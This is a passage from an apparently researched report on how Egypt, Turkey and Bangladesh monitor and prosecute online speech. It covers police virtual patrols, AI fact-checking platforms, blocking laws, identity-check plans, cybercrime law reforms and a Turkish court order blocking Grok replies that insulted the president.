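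The 2025 wave of arrests began in July, when a TikTok user who claimed to be related to the former president Hosni Mubarak accused an actress and several female performers of trafficking in human organs. The actress filed a complaint and police arrested the user. Within hours, 32 lawyers filed complaints at police stations in greater Cairo against other women on TikTok, under the slogan "Let's clean the community up". Police arrested three female performers, one of them a minor, and later arrested tattoo artists and programme hosts. The official statements on these arrests didn't mention organ trafficking. The charges were indecency, threatening family values and misuse of social media, in some cases with money laundering, drugs or weapons added.

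Courts had dealt with several of these cases by January 2026.

| Defendant | First sentence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahrousa Gamal, known as Umm Sajda | Two years and 200,000 pounds, December 2025 | No appeal ruling by early February 2026, when AFTE published |
| Mohamed Abdel Aaty, host of a satirical talk show | Two years and 100,000 pounds | Appeal court cut the prison term to three months, January 2026 |
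| Maryam Ayman, known as Suzy al-Urduniya | Six months, December 2025 | Her second prosecution over the same videos, after one in 2024 |

AFTE attributes Gamal's sentence to the "family values" offence in Article 25, but her fine is twice that article's maximum. The court must therefore have also relied on another provision, perhaps Article 27, whose range includes the fine. Abdel Aaty's original sentence was the minimum under Article 27. On appeal he received a prison term shorter than the minimum in Article 25, which suggests that the judges convicted him of a lesser offence. Because the same kind of video can bring three months or two years in prison, performers have little basis for judging what is safe to post.

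Satire about prices or prisons has brought heavier charges. In 2022 police arrested TikTok users who had complained about rising prices, and prosecutors charged them with spreading false news and joining a terrorist organisation. In 2023 prosecutors brought similar charges against Mohamed Hossam El-Din and Basma Hegazy over a comic video about a prison visit. Prosecutors have also accused four men aged 18 to 22 of joining a terrorist group and inciting a terrorist act after the men promoted a gathering in Batman costumes at a metro station in Helwan, south of Cairo, to settle who was the real Batman. The four spent more than a year in detention awaiting trial.

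None of these cases needed automated detection. Hossam's case and the 2025 wave both began with complaints. The police already knew about Ayman's videos from the year before, and TikTok's recommendation system had shown many of the other clips to large audiences long before any officer saw them. People who post for a small circle would be harder to find by hand. AFTE reports that investigators used clips with a narrow audience, such as tattoo artists' videos for enthusiasts, but it describes them as examining the accounts of people already accused.

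### The cabinet's AI platforms

The AI systems that Egypt has announced for judging online content belong to the cabinet, not the police. On 7 December 2025, Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly presented a platform that checks the accuracy of news and flags "false or misleading" reports about the state, society and the economy. *Egypt to use AI to tackle false news with harsher penalties considered* (Tabikha, 2025) reported that the cabinet's Information and Decision Support Centre had developed the platform and was testing it as an aid to human review. Arab Finance's *Egypt moves to step up anti-rumor measures* attributes the platform to the cabinet media centre and reports that it analyses news and images within seconds.

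At the December meeting where the government announced the platform, officials discussed higher penalties for false news and agreed on specialised monitoring units that would assess disputed content and start legal steps where necessary. The interior and justice ministers attended, Zawia3 reported. A later cabinet meeting took up a proposal for early-warning units in every ministry, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt moves to tighten penalties, expand data access*. SceneNow's *Egypt Launches AI Platform to Combat Fake News* describes the tool as a way to act faster against people who deliberately spread fabricated information. The government thus intended the platform to support enforcement, but there is no documented case of its output leading to an arrest.

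Zawia3 lists several recent prosecutions for false news, including a five-year sentence for the economist Abdel Khalek Farouk in October 2025. Those cases began before Madbouly presented the platform and show no sign of AI use. They do show that prosecutors have ample legal grounds for such charges. Article 80(d) of the Penal Code punishes spreading false news abroad about Egypt, and prosecutors often treat anything posted online as published abroad. Khaled El-Balshy, the head of the Journalists' Syndicate, called higher fines a "backward and unconstitutional approach" and asked instead for the freedom of information law that the constitution has long required.

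In October 2026 the Cabinet Media Centre launched Chat Egypt, which may be a successor to the 2025 platform. CairoScene's *Chat Egypt Launches as AI-Powered Fact-Checking Platform* describes a system that checks text, images and videos for manipulation, provides official statistics and answers citizens' questions. Its information comes from ministries and governorates, which have supplied more than 21,000 entries so far, and from officials' daily statements to the media. The platform carries a disclaimer that its answers may contain errors and don't replace official documents. That would make its output hard to use as evidence in court, but it wouldn't stop an official from using the system to decide which posts to look at.

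The choice of data is a bigger problem than the occasional error. A system that checks claims against government statements can establish whether a post contradicts the government, but not whether it is false. Matsadda2sh, an Egyptian fact-checking platform, found 88 inaccurate statements by ministers, members of parliament and heads of government bodies between June and mid-December 2025, and rated 28 of them misleading as well. If such statements enter the database, a user who corrects one would appear to be spreading a rumour.

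Egypt's national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, also sets a goal of using AI to gauge public opinion, according to AFTE's *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026). The government could do this through surveys or by collecting posts in bulk. In July 2026, Egypt's bills to regulate AI were still drafts, and its ethical guidelines referred to human rights only in general terms.

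The newest proposal is a national AI platform to detect online risks to children and assess whether social media companies comply with child protection rules. The government was considering it in December 2026, according to Whitehead's *Egypt Considers AI Platform to Detect Online Risks to Children* (2026). The most likely operators are the Supreme Council for Media Regulation and the National Telecom Regulatory Authority, which wrote the current rules for children's accounts. Their joint decision bans independent accounts for children under 13 and requires a locked "safe mode" for those aged 13 to 15, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt bans social media accounts for under-13s* (2026).

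There is no documented link between this plan and prosecutions, and its stated targets are companies. Its relevance to prosecutions would depend on what the platform treated as a risk. Software that looks for adults who approach children would have little to do with Article 25, but software that looks for indecent videos would flag much the same clips that police already act on, including those of teenagers. One of the performers arrested in July 2025 was a minor. The platform's likely scope is hard to judge because the regulators announced their decision on 17 September without publishing the full text. Masaar (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists, joined EIPR in asking them to release it and explain its legal basis.

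## Turkey: police virtual patrols and the insult and disinformation offences

Turkish police publish yearly totals for their social media monitoring, so it is easier to measure than Egypt's, which the Interior Ministry documents through cases it chooses to publicise. In what the police call "virtual patrols", officers search public posts for offences without waiting for a complaint. In 2025 they examined 257,481 accounts and gave prosecutors the names of 162,298 users. They also detained 8,471 people, nearly four in five of whom were released without conditions. In 2026 the head of the police cybercrime department told members of parliament which kinds of search use AI and did not mention insults or disinformation.

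### Two offences and a blocking law

Article 299 of the Turkish Penal Code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison. The term rises by a sixth if the insult is public, as social media posts usually are, and a prosecution needs the justice minister's permission. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found proceedings under the article incompatible with freedom of expression, because heads of state should not have more protection from criticism than other people. Turkey has not changed the article since, according to *Turkey expands social media monitoring, reviewing 600,000 accounts in 2025* by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group of exiled Turkish journalists.

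Parliament added Article 217/A, the disinformation offence, in October 2022. It carries one to three years in prison for publicly spreading false information about the country's security, public order or general health. Prosecutors must also show that the person acted solely to cause anxiety, fear or panic, and that the post could disturb public peace. On paper, this makes the offence harder to prove than the one in Pakistan's section 26A, which requires no such motive. But the sentence rises by half if the offender hid their identity, for example by using a pseudonym.

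About 1,500 proceedings followed in the first two years, 66 of them against journalists, according to *Discipline and punish* by OSW, a Warsaw research centre. The headline of the Turkish article it cites gives 4,590 people investigated and 33 jailed. The two figures probably measure different stages, but by either count, few investigations led to pretrial detention.

Prosecutors used the disinformation offence more often in 2025 and opened many cases on their own initiative, according to *Social Media Accounts Subjected to Legal Action* by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that tracks online censorship. The Bakırköy prosecutor's office in Istanbul investigated a user for wrongly posting that a convicted man had left prison, a claim that is easy to check. In another case, the Istanbul prosecutor's office announced the jailing of the person behind the X account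 @Pamenarti, who had made allegations about the betting site tuttur.com. Such allegations can take a long investigation to prove or disprove, and the suspect was jailed before a trial could settle whether they were true.

Law No. 5651, passed in 2007, lets authorities remove or block content on grounds that include obscenity, gambling, threats to public security and insults to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Foreign platforms with more than a million daily users must appoint a representative in Turkey, store user data there and delete content within four hours of receiving a court order. If a platform refuses, the authorities can slow its traffic and ban advertisements on it.

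The Constitutional Court has struck down parts of this law, including Article 9, which lost its force in October 2024. Article 8/A, the urgent procedure described in İFÖD's *Authority to block access*, remained. At the request of the presidency or certain ministries, the head of the telecom regulator, BTK, could order a block to protect national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. The *FreeWebTurkey 2024-2025 Internet Censorship Report* (2025), from the Turkish legal aid group for journalists MLSA, analysed 105 decisions by 70 courts against news sites, journalists and civil society. The decisions blocked 3,330 web addresses. The authorities also used Article 8/A during the protests of March 2025, when X reported that they wanted it to restrict more than 700 accounts.

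### What the patrols count

The police figures below come from the annual activity reports that İFÖD compiled. The percentages are calculated from them.

| Year | Accounts examined | Users identified | People detained | Jailed pending trial | Under judicial supervision | Released without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 138,333 | 60,652 (44%) | 917 | 44 | 162 | 711 (78%) |
| 2023 | 172,795 | 72,727 (42%) | 1,302 | 132 | 334 | 836 (64%) |
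| 2024 | 198,364 | 86,170 (43%) | 3,317 | 384 | 879 | 2,054 (62%) |
| 2025 | 257,481 | 162,298 (63%) | 8,471 | 496 | 1,360 | 6,615 (78%) |

The police say these cases include speech offences (terrorist propaganda, incitement to hatred, insults to the president and state institutions, and offences against Atatürk's memory) as well as drug sales and violence against women and animals. The totals don't separate these categories, so nobody outside the police can tell how many of the 162,298 people were counted for criticising a politician.

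The gendarmerie, a separate force that polices mainly rural areas, examined another 342,699 accounts in 2025 and identified 47,936 users. Together the two forces examined 600,180 accounts, compared with 374,030 in 2024. The gendarmerie deals with about 15% of crime in Turkey, according to the police cybercrime chief, yet it examined 57% of the accounts. It identified the users of 14% of the accounts it examined, compared with 63% for the police. The most likely explanation is that the two forces mean different things by "examined", perhaps a quick look in one case and an opened file in the other. If so, their combined total has no clear meaning, although the number of identified users should be more reliable.

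Comparisons with 2022 also need care because the Interior Ministry published its own figures for that year, 188,689 accounts examined and 1,787 people detained, both well above the police figures. The ministry oversees both the police and the gendarmerie, so the gendarmerie probably accounts for much of the difference. It is sounder to compare the police totals for 2022 and 2025, which show an 86% rise in accounts examined and a more than ninefold increase in detentions. Comparing the 2025 police total with the ministry's 2022 total gives a 36% rise in accounts examined.

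İFÖD's running total is 1.1 million accounts examined since 2018. It uses the ministry's figures through 2022 and police figures after that, so it leaves out the gendarmerie in the most recent years. İFÖD had little choice, because the ministry published no figures for 2023 and a freedom of information request produced nothing. The ministry's earlier figures were also inconsistent: its weekly counts for 2018 added up to 26,996 accounts, but its year-end statement gave 42,406.

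The largest change in the table is in the share of examined accounts whose users the police identified, which stayed at 42 to 44% for three years and then jumped to 63% in 2025. İFÖD attributes the 2025 surge mainly to the aftermath of 19 March, when police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition mayor of Istanbul, and protests broke out. But in the two days that followed, the ministry announced 326 suspected accounts, a tiny part of the year's total. The cybercrime chief also reported about 60,000 detections in the first half of 2025, out of 210,000 for the year across both forces. He was probably counting identified users, since the two forces identified 210,234 that year. If so, most of the identifications came after the protests had peaked.

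He suggested other reasons. Police found ten times as many gang-related posts in 2025 as in 2024, and Telegram, a messaging service that had shared little information, began to answer requests after Turkey blocked its competitor Discord in 2024. Both would raise the number of identified users without any change in how the police treat critics. But they don't show that political cases stayed flat, because the police publish no separate count of them.

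### Detention and release

Of the 8,471 people police detained in 2025, 496 (6%) were jailed pending trial. Another 1,360 were released under judicial supervision, which can include travel bans and regular visits to a police station, and 6,615 were released without conditions. Bianet, a Turkish news site, writes that these 6,615 people faced no further action. İFÖD and the Stockholm Center for Freedom say only that they were released, which is the safer reading because a prosecutor can release a suspect and still bring a case.

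Detentions rose by 5,154 from 2024 to 2025, but the number of people judges jailed rose by only 112.

A high release rate doesn't by itself mean that the cases were weak. Judges are supposed to jail people before trial only for a particular reason, such as a risk that they will flee or destroy evidence, so a person accused of insulting the president could be guilty and still be rightly released. But if there was no such reason to hold someone who had written a post, and the post was already saved, police could usually have sent a summons instead. Turkish law normally allows police to hold a suspect for up to 24 hours before bringing them before a judge, and longer for offences committed by groups, so a person can be punished with a night in a cell without a court ordering it.

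Police also did not detain most of the users they identified in 2025. The published totals don't show what prosecutors did with the names of the roughly 154,000 who were never detained. Some of them will have received a summons or an indictment, and many may never have heard anything.

The weak step between collecting a post and bringing a charge therefore seems to come after identification, when someone has to decide whether the post is a crime. The police can find accounts and, increasingly, name their owners, but they are much less successful at producing cases that a judge considers urgent. Better software for finding posts would not fix that, and might make it worse by sending more names to the same prosecutors.

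Courts have also questioned the legal basis of the patrols. In 2017 the government used an emergency decree to amend the law on police powers, allowing officers investigating online crimes to obtain internet subscribers' identities and search online to work out which prosecutor was responsible. The Constitutional Court annulled the provision in 2020. According to Bianet, the court held that the constitution protects personal data and that police may investigate an identified person only on a prosecutor's instructions. The police identified 30,091 users in 2020 and more than five times as many in 2025. They may argue that anyone can read public posts or that prosecutors direct the work, but the annulled provision covered how police learn an account holder's name, the part that matters most to that person.

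### How much of the work software does

The best evidence on AI in the patrols comes from Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi's *İçişleri Bakanlığı Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2026), the Turkish parliament's transcript of a visit to the police cybercrime department on 25 June 2026. The visitors were members of a committee on the risks children face online, which parliament had formed after attacks on schools in Şanlıurfa and Kahramanmaraş provinces. The department's head, Salih Gözüm, described his 700 staff's work and how far they have automated it.

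| Task | Use of AI, as Gözüm described it in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | The department's own AI has found it for seven months, replacing manual searches |
| Illegal betting and online gambling | AI has found it for six months, replacing manual searches |
| Money laundering | A program analyses financial crime reports in minutes instead of weeks or months |
| Gang posts, including offers by contract killers | Police began to use AI in 2026, and officers assess the results |
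| Phishing | In preparation |
| All other criminal content, by subject | In development, under a project he called "siber ajans" |

He said two of the five crime-fighting units could detect offences with AI, whereas the United States and China could do so in every field. He told the committee that the department would soon open an AI branch. He never mentioned AI in connection with insults to the president or disinformation, but members had come to ask about children, so he had little reason to discuss political speech. The last project in the table would cover such speech if it works as he described.

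He acknowledged that some of the posts found in the gang searches are young people joking with each other. His staff therefore send suspected contract killers to the organised crime unit, which assesses them and asks a prosecutor for instructions. GPT-4.1 made a similar kind of error with Turkish sarcasm, but here officers at least look for it.

Gözüm also said that if a prosecutor decides a post is not a crime, the police start following it in case a crime comes later. He added that they now saw a need to do this with AI instead of by hand. A prosecutor's decision would normally end a suspicion, but here it leads to further monitoring. With software, the police could easily keep watching everyone prosecutors had cleared, and the number of people watched would grow with each false flag.

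The Interior Ministry's announcements provide stronger evidence of large-scale automatic processing of political posts. After İmamoğlu was detained, the ministry said it had identified 18,647,269 posts about the detention on X by 6 a.m. the next day, 66% of them from named accounts and 34% from bots. During the wildfires of July 2025, it counted 3,375,499 posts from 950,597 accounts, and described 36% of the accounts as bots and 2.33 million of the posts as "negative and manipulative".

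Reading every İmamoğlu post at ten seconds each would have taken about 6,500 people a full working day, so these numbers did not come from people reading all the posts. A keyword search is enough to count posts, but separating bots from people, or negative posts from the rest, requires some kind of classifier unless the ministry extrapolated from a sample. Commercial brand-tracking tools offer both kinds of sorting, so the ministry would not have needed a police system.

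Hardly any of those posts led to a case. The ministry announced proceedings against 13 people over the wildfire posts, about one for every 179,000 posts it had called negative and manipulative. After the İmamoğlu detention it named 326 accounts, about one for every 57,000 posts. A label such as "negative" is therefore of almost no use in predicting who will be prosecuted. Someone must have chosen those few another way, perhaps by the size of their following or through complaints. Any citizen can complain to the authorities through the Presidential Communication Centre, which received more than 4.5 million submissions in 2024, according to OSW.

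The Blavatnik School of Government's *Türkiye* (2026) lists AI tools used in Turkish criminal justice as of March 2026, but none for monitoring online speech. It covers a narcotics system called ASENA, which searches phone records, payments and locations for suspicious links, and a Justice Ministry tool that matches new case files with known terrorist organisations. But it also omits the police's own program for finding child abuse material, which Gözüm says was already running by then. A tool's absence from such a survey is therefore weak evidence that police don't have it, in Turkey or in Pakistan.

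Available documents show automated detection of child abuse material and illegal betting, early use of it on gang posts, and automatic counting and labelling of political posts in bulk. They do not link a classifier to any particular prosecution for insult or disinformation. A contract for the ministry's counting software, or a police file that states how officers found a post, could show such a link.

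### The court order against Grok

In July 2025 Turkish authorities applied these speech rules to text written by a chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had answered questions in Turkish from users on X, and some of its public replies contained vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and members of his family. The Ankara prosecutor's office opened an investigation into insults to Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. It also asked for restrictions under the internet law, citing a threat to public order. On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara approved the request and ordered the telecom regulator to carry it out. The order covered about 50 posts and left the rest of the service available.

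Article 299 fits badly when an AI model's reply insults the president, because it assumes a human offender and a model has no intent that a court could examine. Prosecutors could try to charge the user who prompted the reply, but that user may have asked an innocent question. They could pursue the company behind the model, which is in the United States. Or they could charge people who repost the reply with approval, which is probably the easiest case to bring and the greatest risk to ordinary users.

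Blocking avoids the problem, because a court can block a post without establishing who committed a crime, as long as it considers the text dangerous to public order. Law No. 5651 could therefore be used against a chatbot immediately, without amendment. But blocking is a poor remedy, because Grok writes a new reply each time, and removing 50 of them does not prevent the next. Only the developer can do that, by changing the model or its instructions. Such an order has practical force because of the threat of a wider block, which gives a company a reason to make its chatbot more cautious about Turkish politics for all users.

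### New blocking powers in 2026

On 3 July 2026 the ruling Justice and Development Party submitted a bill to move internet powers from BTK to the Cybersecurity Directorate, which the president had created by decree in 2025. Gözüm had told the committee a week earlier that the directorate was taking over the blocking work. Parliament adopted the bill as Law No. 7590, and it is now in force, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom.

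This is the second such transfer in a decade. Ali Safa Korkut writes on the press freedom site Expression Interrupted that the government dissolved an earlier regulator in 2016 and gave its duties to BTK. Korkut objects less to the transfer than to a new power that comes with it, because the law doesn't set that power's limits. Under Article 8/A, BTK's head acted on a request from the presidency or a ministry. Özgenç (2026) wrote in *BTK powers to be transferred to the Cybersecurity Directorate* that the bill would let the directorate order removals and blocks on its own initiative.

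Internet providers, hosting companies and data centres must obey the directorate's orders within two hours. The directorate has 24 hours to submit an order to a judge, who has another 48 hours to rule. If the judge doesn't rule in time, the order lapses, according to *New cybersecurity framework amendments adopted by parliament await official gazette publication*, a summary by the Turkish law firm Moroğlu Arseven. İFÖD fears that the open wording would allow the directorate to slow traffic or filter communications before any judge has seen the order.

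The lapse is a safeguard against blocks that last for months but does little against short ones. When police surrounded the Istanbul headquarters of the opposition Republican People's Party in September 2025, the authorities slowed X, WhatsApp and six other services for about 21 hours. A restriction that short could end before the directorate had to tell a judge about it.

### Identity checks

Justice Minister Akın Gürlek has announced a law that would require people to verify their identity before they post, comment or share on social media. Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper, reported that existing accounts might get a transition period, after which unverified ones could face restrictions. Gürlek argues that anonymity enables intimidation campaigns and false information, and that people will behave better if they can be held responsible. Victims of anonymous harassment have good reason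 to want this, since a complaint is useless if nobody can identify the harasser.

It is less clear whether the plan needs its own law. Parliament adopted Law No. 7578 on 22 April 2026, and some of its rules were due to take effect on 1 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Law on Amendments to the Social Services Law*. CMS's *Türkiye's amends Internet Law with new framework for digital game platforms* attributes the law to concern about harmful content, cyberbullying and other risks to children. The law restricts social media for children under 15 and requires parental controls, according to Gün + Partners' *Recent Amendments To The Internet Law Numbered 5651* (2026). But a report covered in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocked 232,000 websites in 2025 as digital censorship expanded* warned that an amendment due in November would make all users verify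 their identity through e-Devlet, the state's online services portal.

The two accounts may describe the same mechanism. A platform can't keep out 14-year-olds without checking everyone's age, and if it does so through a state portal, adults must identify themselves too. When discussing the November rules, Gözüm also said the police were waiting for the Cybersecurity Directorate to develop a system for social media logins and identity checks. He wanted citizens' data to stay with the state rather than go to the platforms. The system had therefore not been built by late June.

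To identify the person behind an account, an officer currently needs records from both the platform and the telecom company, and records from foreign platforms are harder to get. After the school attacks, Turkish police sent about 700 emergency requests about possible further killings to Telegram, TikTok, Instagram and Discord, and got answers to roughly three quarters of them. Platforms have much less reason to answer quickly about an insult to a president, which is legal in many of the countries where these companies are based.

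Identity checks would link each account to a name before the user posted anything. If the state kept the list, as Gözüm prefers, an officer could look up the name without asking the platform, and police software could do the same for every post it flagged. For verified accounts, this would end the delays and refusals that now limit how many critics the police can identify. The only remaining limits would be the number of officers and any rules on access to the list.

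A portal can be designed to confirm to a platform that someone is over 15 without recording which account the person is opening. Such a system would protect children without helping the police identify anyone. But it would not achieve Gürlek's aim of holding users responsible for what they post, which requires a record linking each person to their account.

The checks would not catch everyone either. Of the 326 accounts the ministry named after İmamoğlu's detention, 72 were abroad, and users in Turkey already reach blocked services through VPNs. The system could also name the wrong person. Gözüm told the committee that criminals use illegal databases of citizens' personal data, known as "panels", and that fraudsters had used one to deceive a member of parliament. If someone opens an account with a stolen identity, the person whose identity was stolen could be left to explain the posts. Today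 an officer who traces an internet address knows that it may lead to the wrong member of a household, but a name from the state's register would look like proof.

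## Bangladesh: what changed when the cybercrime law was replaced

Bangladesh replaced its cybercrime law in 2023, 2025 and 2026, which makes it a rare test of whether a new law changes what the state monitors. The 2023 law kept nearly every speech offence. The interim government that took over after the 2024 uprising dropped most of them in 2025 and cancelled the related cases. The state's interception equipment apparently stayed in place throughout. The elected government took office in February 2026 and was tightening the law on online speech again within five months.

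### From the Digital Security Act to the 2025 ordinance

Parliament passed the Digital Security Act (DSA) in 2018, under Sheikh Hasina's Awami League government. It covered hacking and fraud, but also defamation, false information, hurting religious feelings and propaganda against the 1971 liberation war. After years of criticism, the government replaced it in September 2023 with the Cyber Security Act (CSA). Amnesty International's *Repackaging Repression* (2024) finds that the CSA kept 58 of the DSA's 62 provisions, 28 of them word for word. The only new provision made it a crime to file a false case. The clearest improvement for critics was that defamation now carried a fine instead of prison.

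In November 2024, the interim government endorsed annulling the Cyber Security Act and planned to drop seven of its provisions, according to International IDEA's *Interim government scraps Cyber Security Act* (2024). The ordinance that replaced the Act in May 2025 dropped nine, which Prothom Alo's *Govt issues gazette of Cyber Security Ordinance* lists by number. Only five of the nine are mainly about speech.

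| CSA section | Offence | Mainly about speech? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Propaganda against the liberation war or national symbols | Yes |
| 24 | Impersonation | No |
| 25 | Offensive, false or threatening information | Yes |
| 26 | Collecting or using identity data without permission | No |
| 27 | Cyber terrorism | No |
| 28 | Hurting religious feelings | Yes |
| 29 | Defamation | Yes |
| 31 | Posts that damage communal harmony or public order | Yes |
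| 34 | Filing a false case | No |

Incitement to violence remained a crime. The ordinance added offences that few people would object to, such as those on child sexual abuse material, sextortion and revenge porn, and it let law enforcement agencies act against online content, as The Daily Star reported. It also kept the National Cyber Security Agency and the council above it, both from the earlier law, according to Lawyers Club Bangladesh's *A Critical Analysis of Digital Rights Reform and Governance Transformation*. English-language sources use "cyber security", "cyber safety" and "cyber protection" for the same two laws, this ordinance and the Act that followed it.

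### How many people the laws reached

In June 2023 a government minister put the number of DSA cases at 7,000, or about 1,500 a year since the Act took effect. That total includes fraud and hacking cases. The law ministry's September 2024 count of speech cases still under investigation or before a tribunal is a better guide to speech.

| Law | Open speech cases, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Information and Communication Technology Act, 2006 | 279 |
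| Digital Security Act, 2018 | 786 |
| Cyber Security Act, 2023 | 275 |
| Total | 1,340 |

Replacing the law in 2023 did not stop the prosecutions. The new Act led to at least 275 speech cases in about a year, and hundreds of people remained accused under the repealed law. These figures are minimums because they leave out cases that had already ended.

The law adviser, Asif Nazrul, said the 2025 ordinance would end about 95% of CSA cases because they fell under the nine sections it omitted, according to The Financial Express' *Ordinance scraps controversial sections of draconian CSA*. But the law ministry's count included 879 speech cases before the cyber tribunals, out of 5,818 cases of all kinds under the three laws, or about 15%. Most of the gap probably comes from the sections on impersonation and identity data, which ordinary victims use, and from police files that cite several sections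 at once. The 95% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the state prosecuted critics. The reform also seems to have hurt some victims of identity theft, whose cases must have been among those cancelled.

The ordinance ended pending cases and investigations under the nine sections and cancelled sentences and fines already imposed. People accused under the DSA got relief only through a separate amendment later in 2025. The government announced that all DSA cases were void, but the text quoted in The Financial Express' *New cyber safety ordinance provision clears Digital Security Act defendants* cancels sentences under specified sections, so hacking cases presumably continued.

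There seems to be no public total of cases under the 2025 ordinance or the 2026 Act. That total would be the best evidence of whether dropping the offences reduced prosecutions or only moved them to other laws.

### What the monitoring centre bought

The National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC), an arm of the Home Ministry with origins in 2008, handled lawful interception, the access to calls, messages and browsing data that telecom companies must build in for state agencies. Yaron and Khan (2023) reported in Haaretz, in *Israeli Spy Tech Sold to Bangladesh, Despite Dismal Human Rights Record*, that the NTMC also tracked internet and social media use and was responsible for online censorship. They wrote that in 2022 it had bought equipment for intercepting mobile and internet traffic from a company controlled by a former commander of Israeli intelligence's technology unit. Bangladesh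 was not on Israel's list of countries that may buy such technology.

The fullest account of the purchases is "The Digital Police State", a report published in August 2025 by the non-profit Tech Global Institute. It found that the state spent nearly $190 million on at least 160 surveillance technologies between 2015 and 2025, often through intermediaries in third countries, according to Dhaka Stream. The NTMC accounted for 58% of this, spending more than $100 million between 2018 and 2024, The New Nation reported. Its purchases included deep packet inspection equipment, which examines network traffic and can block or log it. Spending rose around the 2018 and 2024 elections, according to a BBC Bangla report carried by Channel i Online.

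Most of this equipment is of little use for finding critical posts. Interception equipment and deep packet inspection work on communications in transit, where the large platforms' encryption hides what people write. Spyware reads the phone of one person, who has to be chosen first. These tools help the authorities investigate critics they already know about.

One purchase comes much closer to speech monitoring. The Daily Star (2025) describes a system, bought for 451 million taka (under $4 million), that can track activity across platforms. The price is about 2% of the spending that Tech Global Institute counted. Kamal Shakil of the trading company Ecomtrade told the newspaper that his company was only the reseller and that the supplier was based in the Netherlands. The NTMC also bought two storage units for Hadoop, software that manages very large datasets. Storage is unlikely to limit the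 monitoring of posts, because ten million posts a day at one kilobyte each would fill less than four terabytes a year, which fits on a single server.

It isn't known whether the tracking platform uses AI to classify posts. The description would also fit a system that only searches for names and keywords and lists connected accounts.

The evidence for other social media tools is weaker. The Report's *AL spent $190 million on surveillance tech to suppress opposition* says that the government's computer emergency response team invested heavily in spyware for monitoring social media, and names Oxygen Forensic Detective and Belkasoft X. Both are forensic programs that investigators mainly use to extract data, such as a suspect's messages, from seized phones and computers. They don't search the public's posts. The article also says that military intelligence bought the spyware FinFisher from Citizen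 Lab, but Citizen Lab is a Canadian research group known for exposing such spyware.

People were certainly reading posts. The Daily Star's *Beyond the Shadows* reports that cyber units in the counter-terrorism police, the Criminal Investigation Department and military intelligence extended their surveillance to blogging forums and social media. Tech Global Institute has also submitted evidence on AI-enabled surveillance to the UN human rights office, but CADE's *Tech Global Institute submission to the OHCHR on digital surveillance* lists camera networks, face recognition, interception and spyware, not software that sorts posts. Automated analysis of speech is plausible and cheap in Bangladesh, as in Pakistan, but no one has documented it.

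### Abolished on paper

After Hasina fell, the interim government dismissed the NTMC's chief, who was then arrested over the use of force against the 2024 protests, according to EUAA's *COI Query Response Q21 Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025). DigiBangla Tech's *Surveillance Study Suggests Two-Layer Transparency Model to Balance Security and Privacy* reports that a government-appointed committee reviewing surveillance proposed abolishing the NTMC.

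In December 2025 the government approved changes to the telecommunications law that seemed to limit surveillance. According to *Advisory council approves Bangladesh Telecommunication (Amendment) Ordinance 2025*, a report by the state news agency BSS, the ordinance abolished the NTMC and set up a Centre for Information Support, which would give technical help with lawful interception but carry out no surveillance itself. The ordinance also made it a crime to use SIM registration data to watch or harass people.

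The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, describes the same reform very differently in its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*. It says the government had reportedly abandoned its earlier plans to dissolve the NTMC and the surveillance system behind it, and had given the new centre broad powers. The home secretary would chair the council overseeing the centre, and its members would include officials from the law ministry and the armed forces. The alliance relied on press reports because the text wasn't public, so it may be wrong on details. But the government's own description is consistent with the alliance's main objection. The new centre belongs to the same ministry as the old one, and someone has to operate the equipment if the centre is to help with interception.

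In its last days in office, the interim government completed the ordinance and told the Home Ministry to draft the detailed rules, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Telecom Reform Reshapes Regulation* (2026). This meant the ministry that had run the NTMC would write the rules for the NTMC's successor.

The new parliament then had to decide what to do with the interim government's 133 ordinances. It settled 120 in six days (bdnews24.com, *Lawmakers pass 91 bills to decide 120 ordinances*, 2026). The telecommunications bill passed on 9 April without opposition or a clause-by-clause debate (DigiBangla Tech, *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote*, 2026). The next day parliament turned the cyber ordinance into an Act.

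Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who had overseen the telecommunications reform for the interim government, welcomed the result but acknowledged that the final version widened the agencies' access under the surveillance provisions, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026). He also pointed to new checks on surveillance and a ban on internet shutdowns. But eight international rights groups argued that the changes had weakened the interim government's protections, as CADE's *Human rights groups urge Bangladesh to reform surveillance laws* reports. In their statement, in Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026), the groups said they had found little public sign of a wider review of surveillance more than five months after the new government took office.

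It is unclear whether the equipment is now run by the old centre, the new one or both under a different name. The evidence suggests that Bangladesh abolished the NTMC's name and legal basis but kept most of its functions.

### The speech offences return

The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which won the 2026 election, had been in opposition under both of Hasina's cybercrime laws. By June its home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, was telling parliament that the new Act did too little about posts that attack the character of important politicians and their families "in the name of freedom of speech". BSS's *Govt to amend cyber security act to check misinformation* (2026) also reports his more practical complaints that people were using AI to produce insulting content and that companies such as Meta often ignored removal requests because no law obliged them to comply. He said some neighbouring countries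 had made Meta act within 24 hours.

Parliament passed an amendment on 30 June, three days after sending it to a committee. The minister in charge said it would update the definitions of misinformation and defamation, introduce stricter penalties and set a deadline for platforms to remove content, according to BSS's *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS* (2026). The telecom regulator and other authorised agencies also gained the power to block content and request user data. Opposition members wanted to consult the public first, but the majority voted them down.

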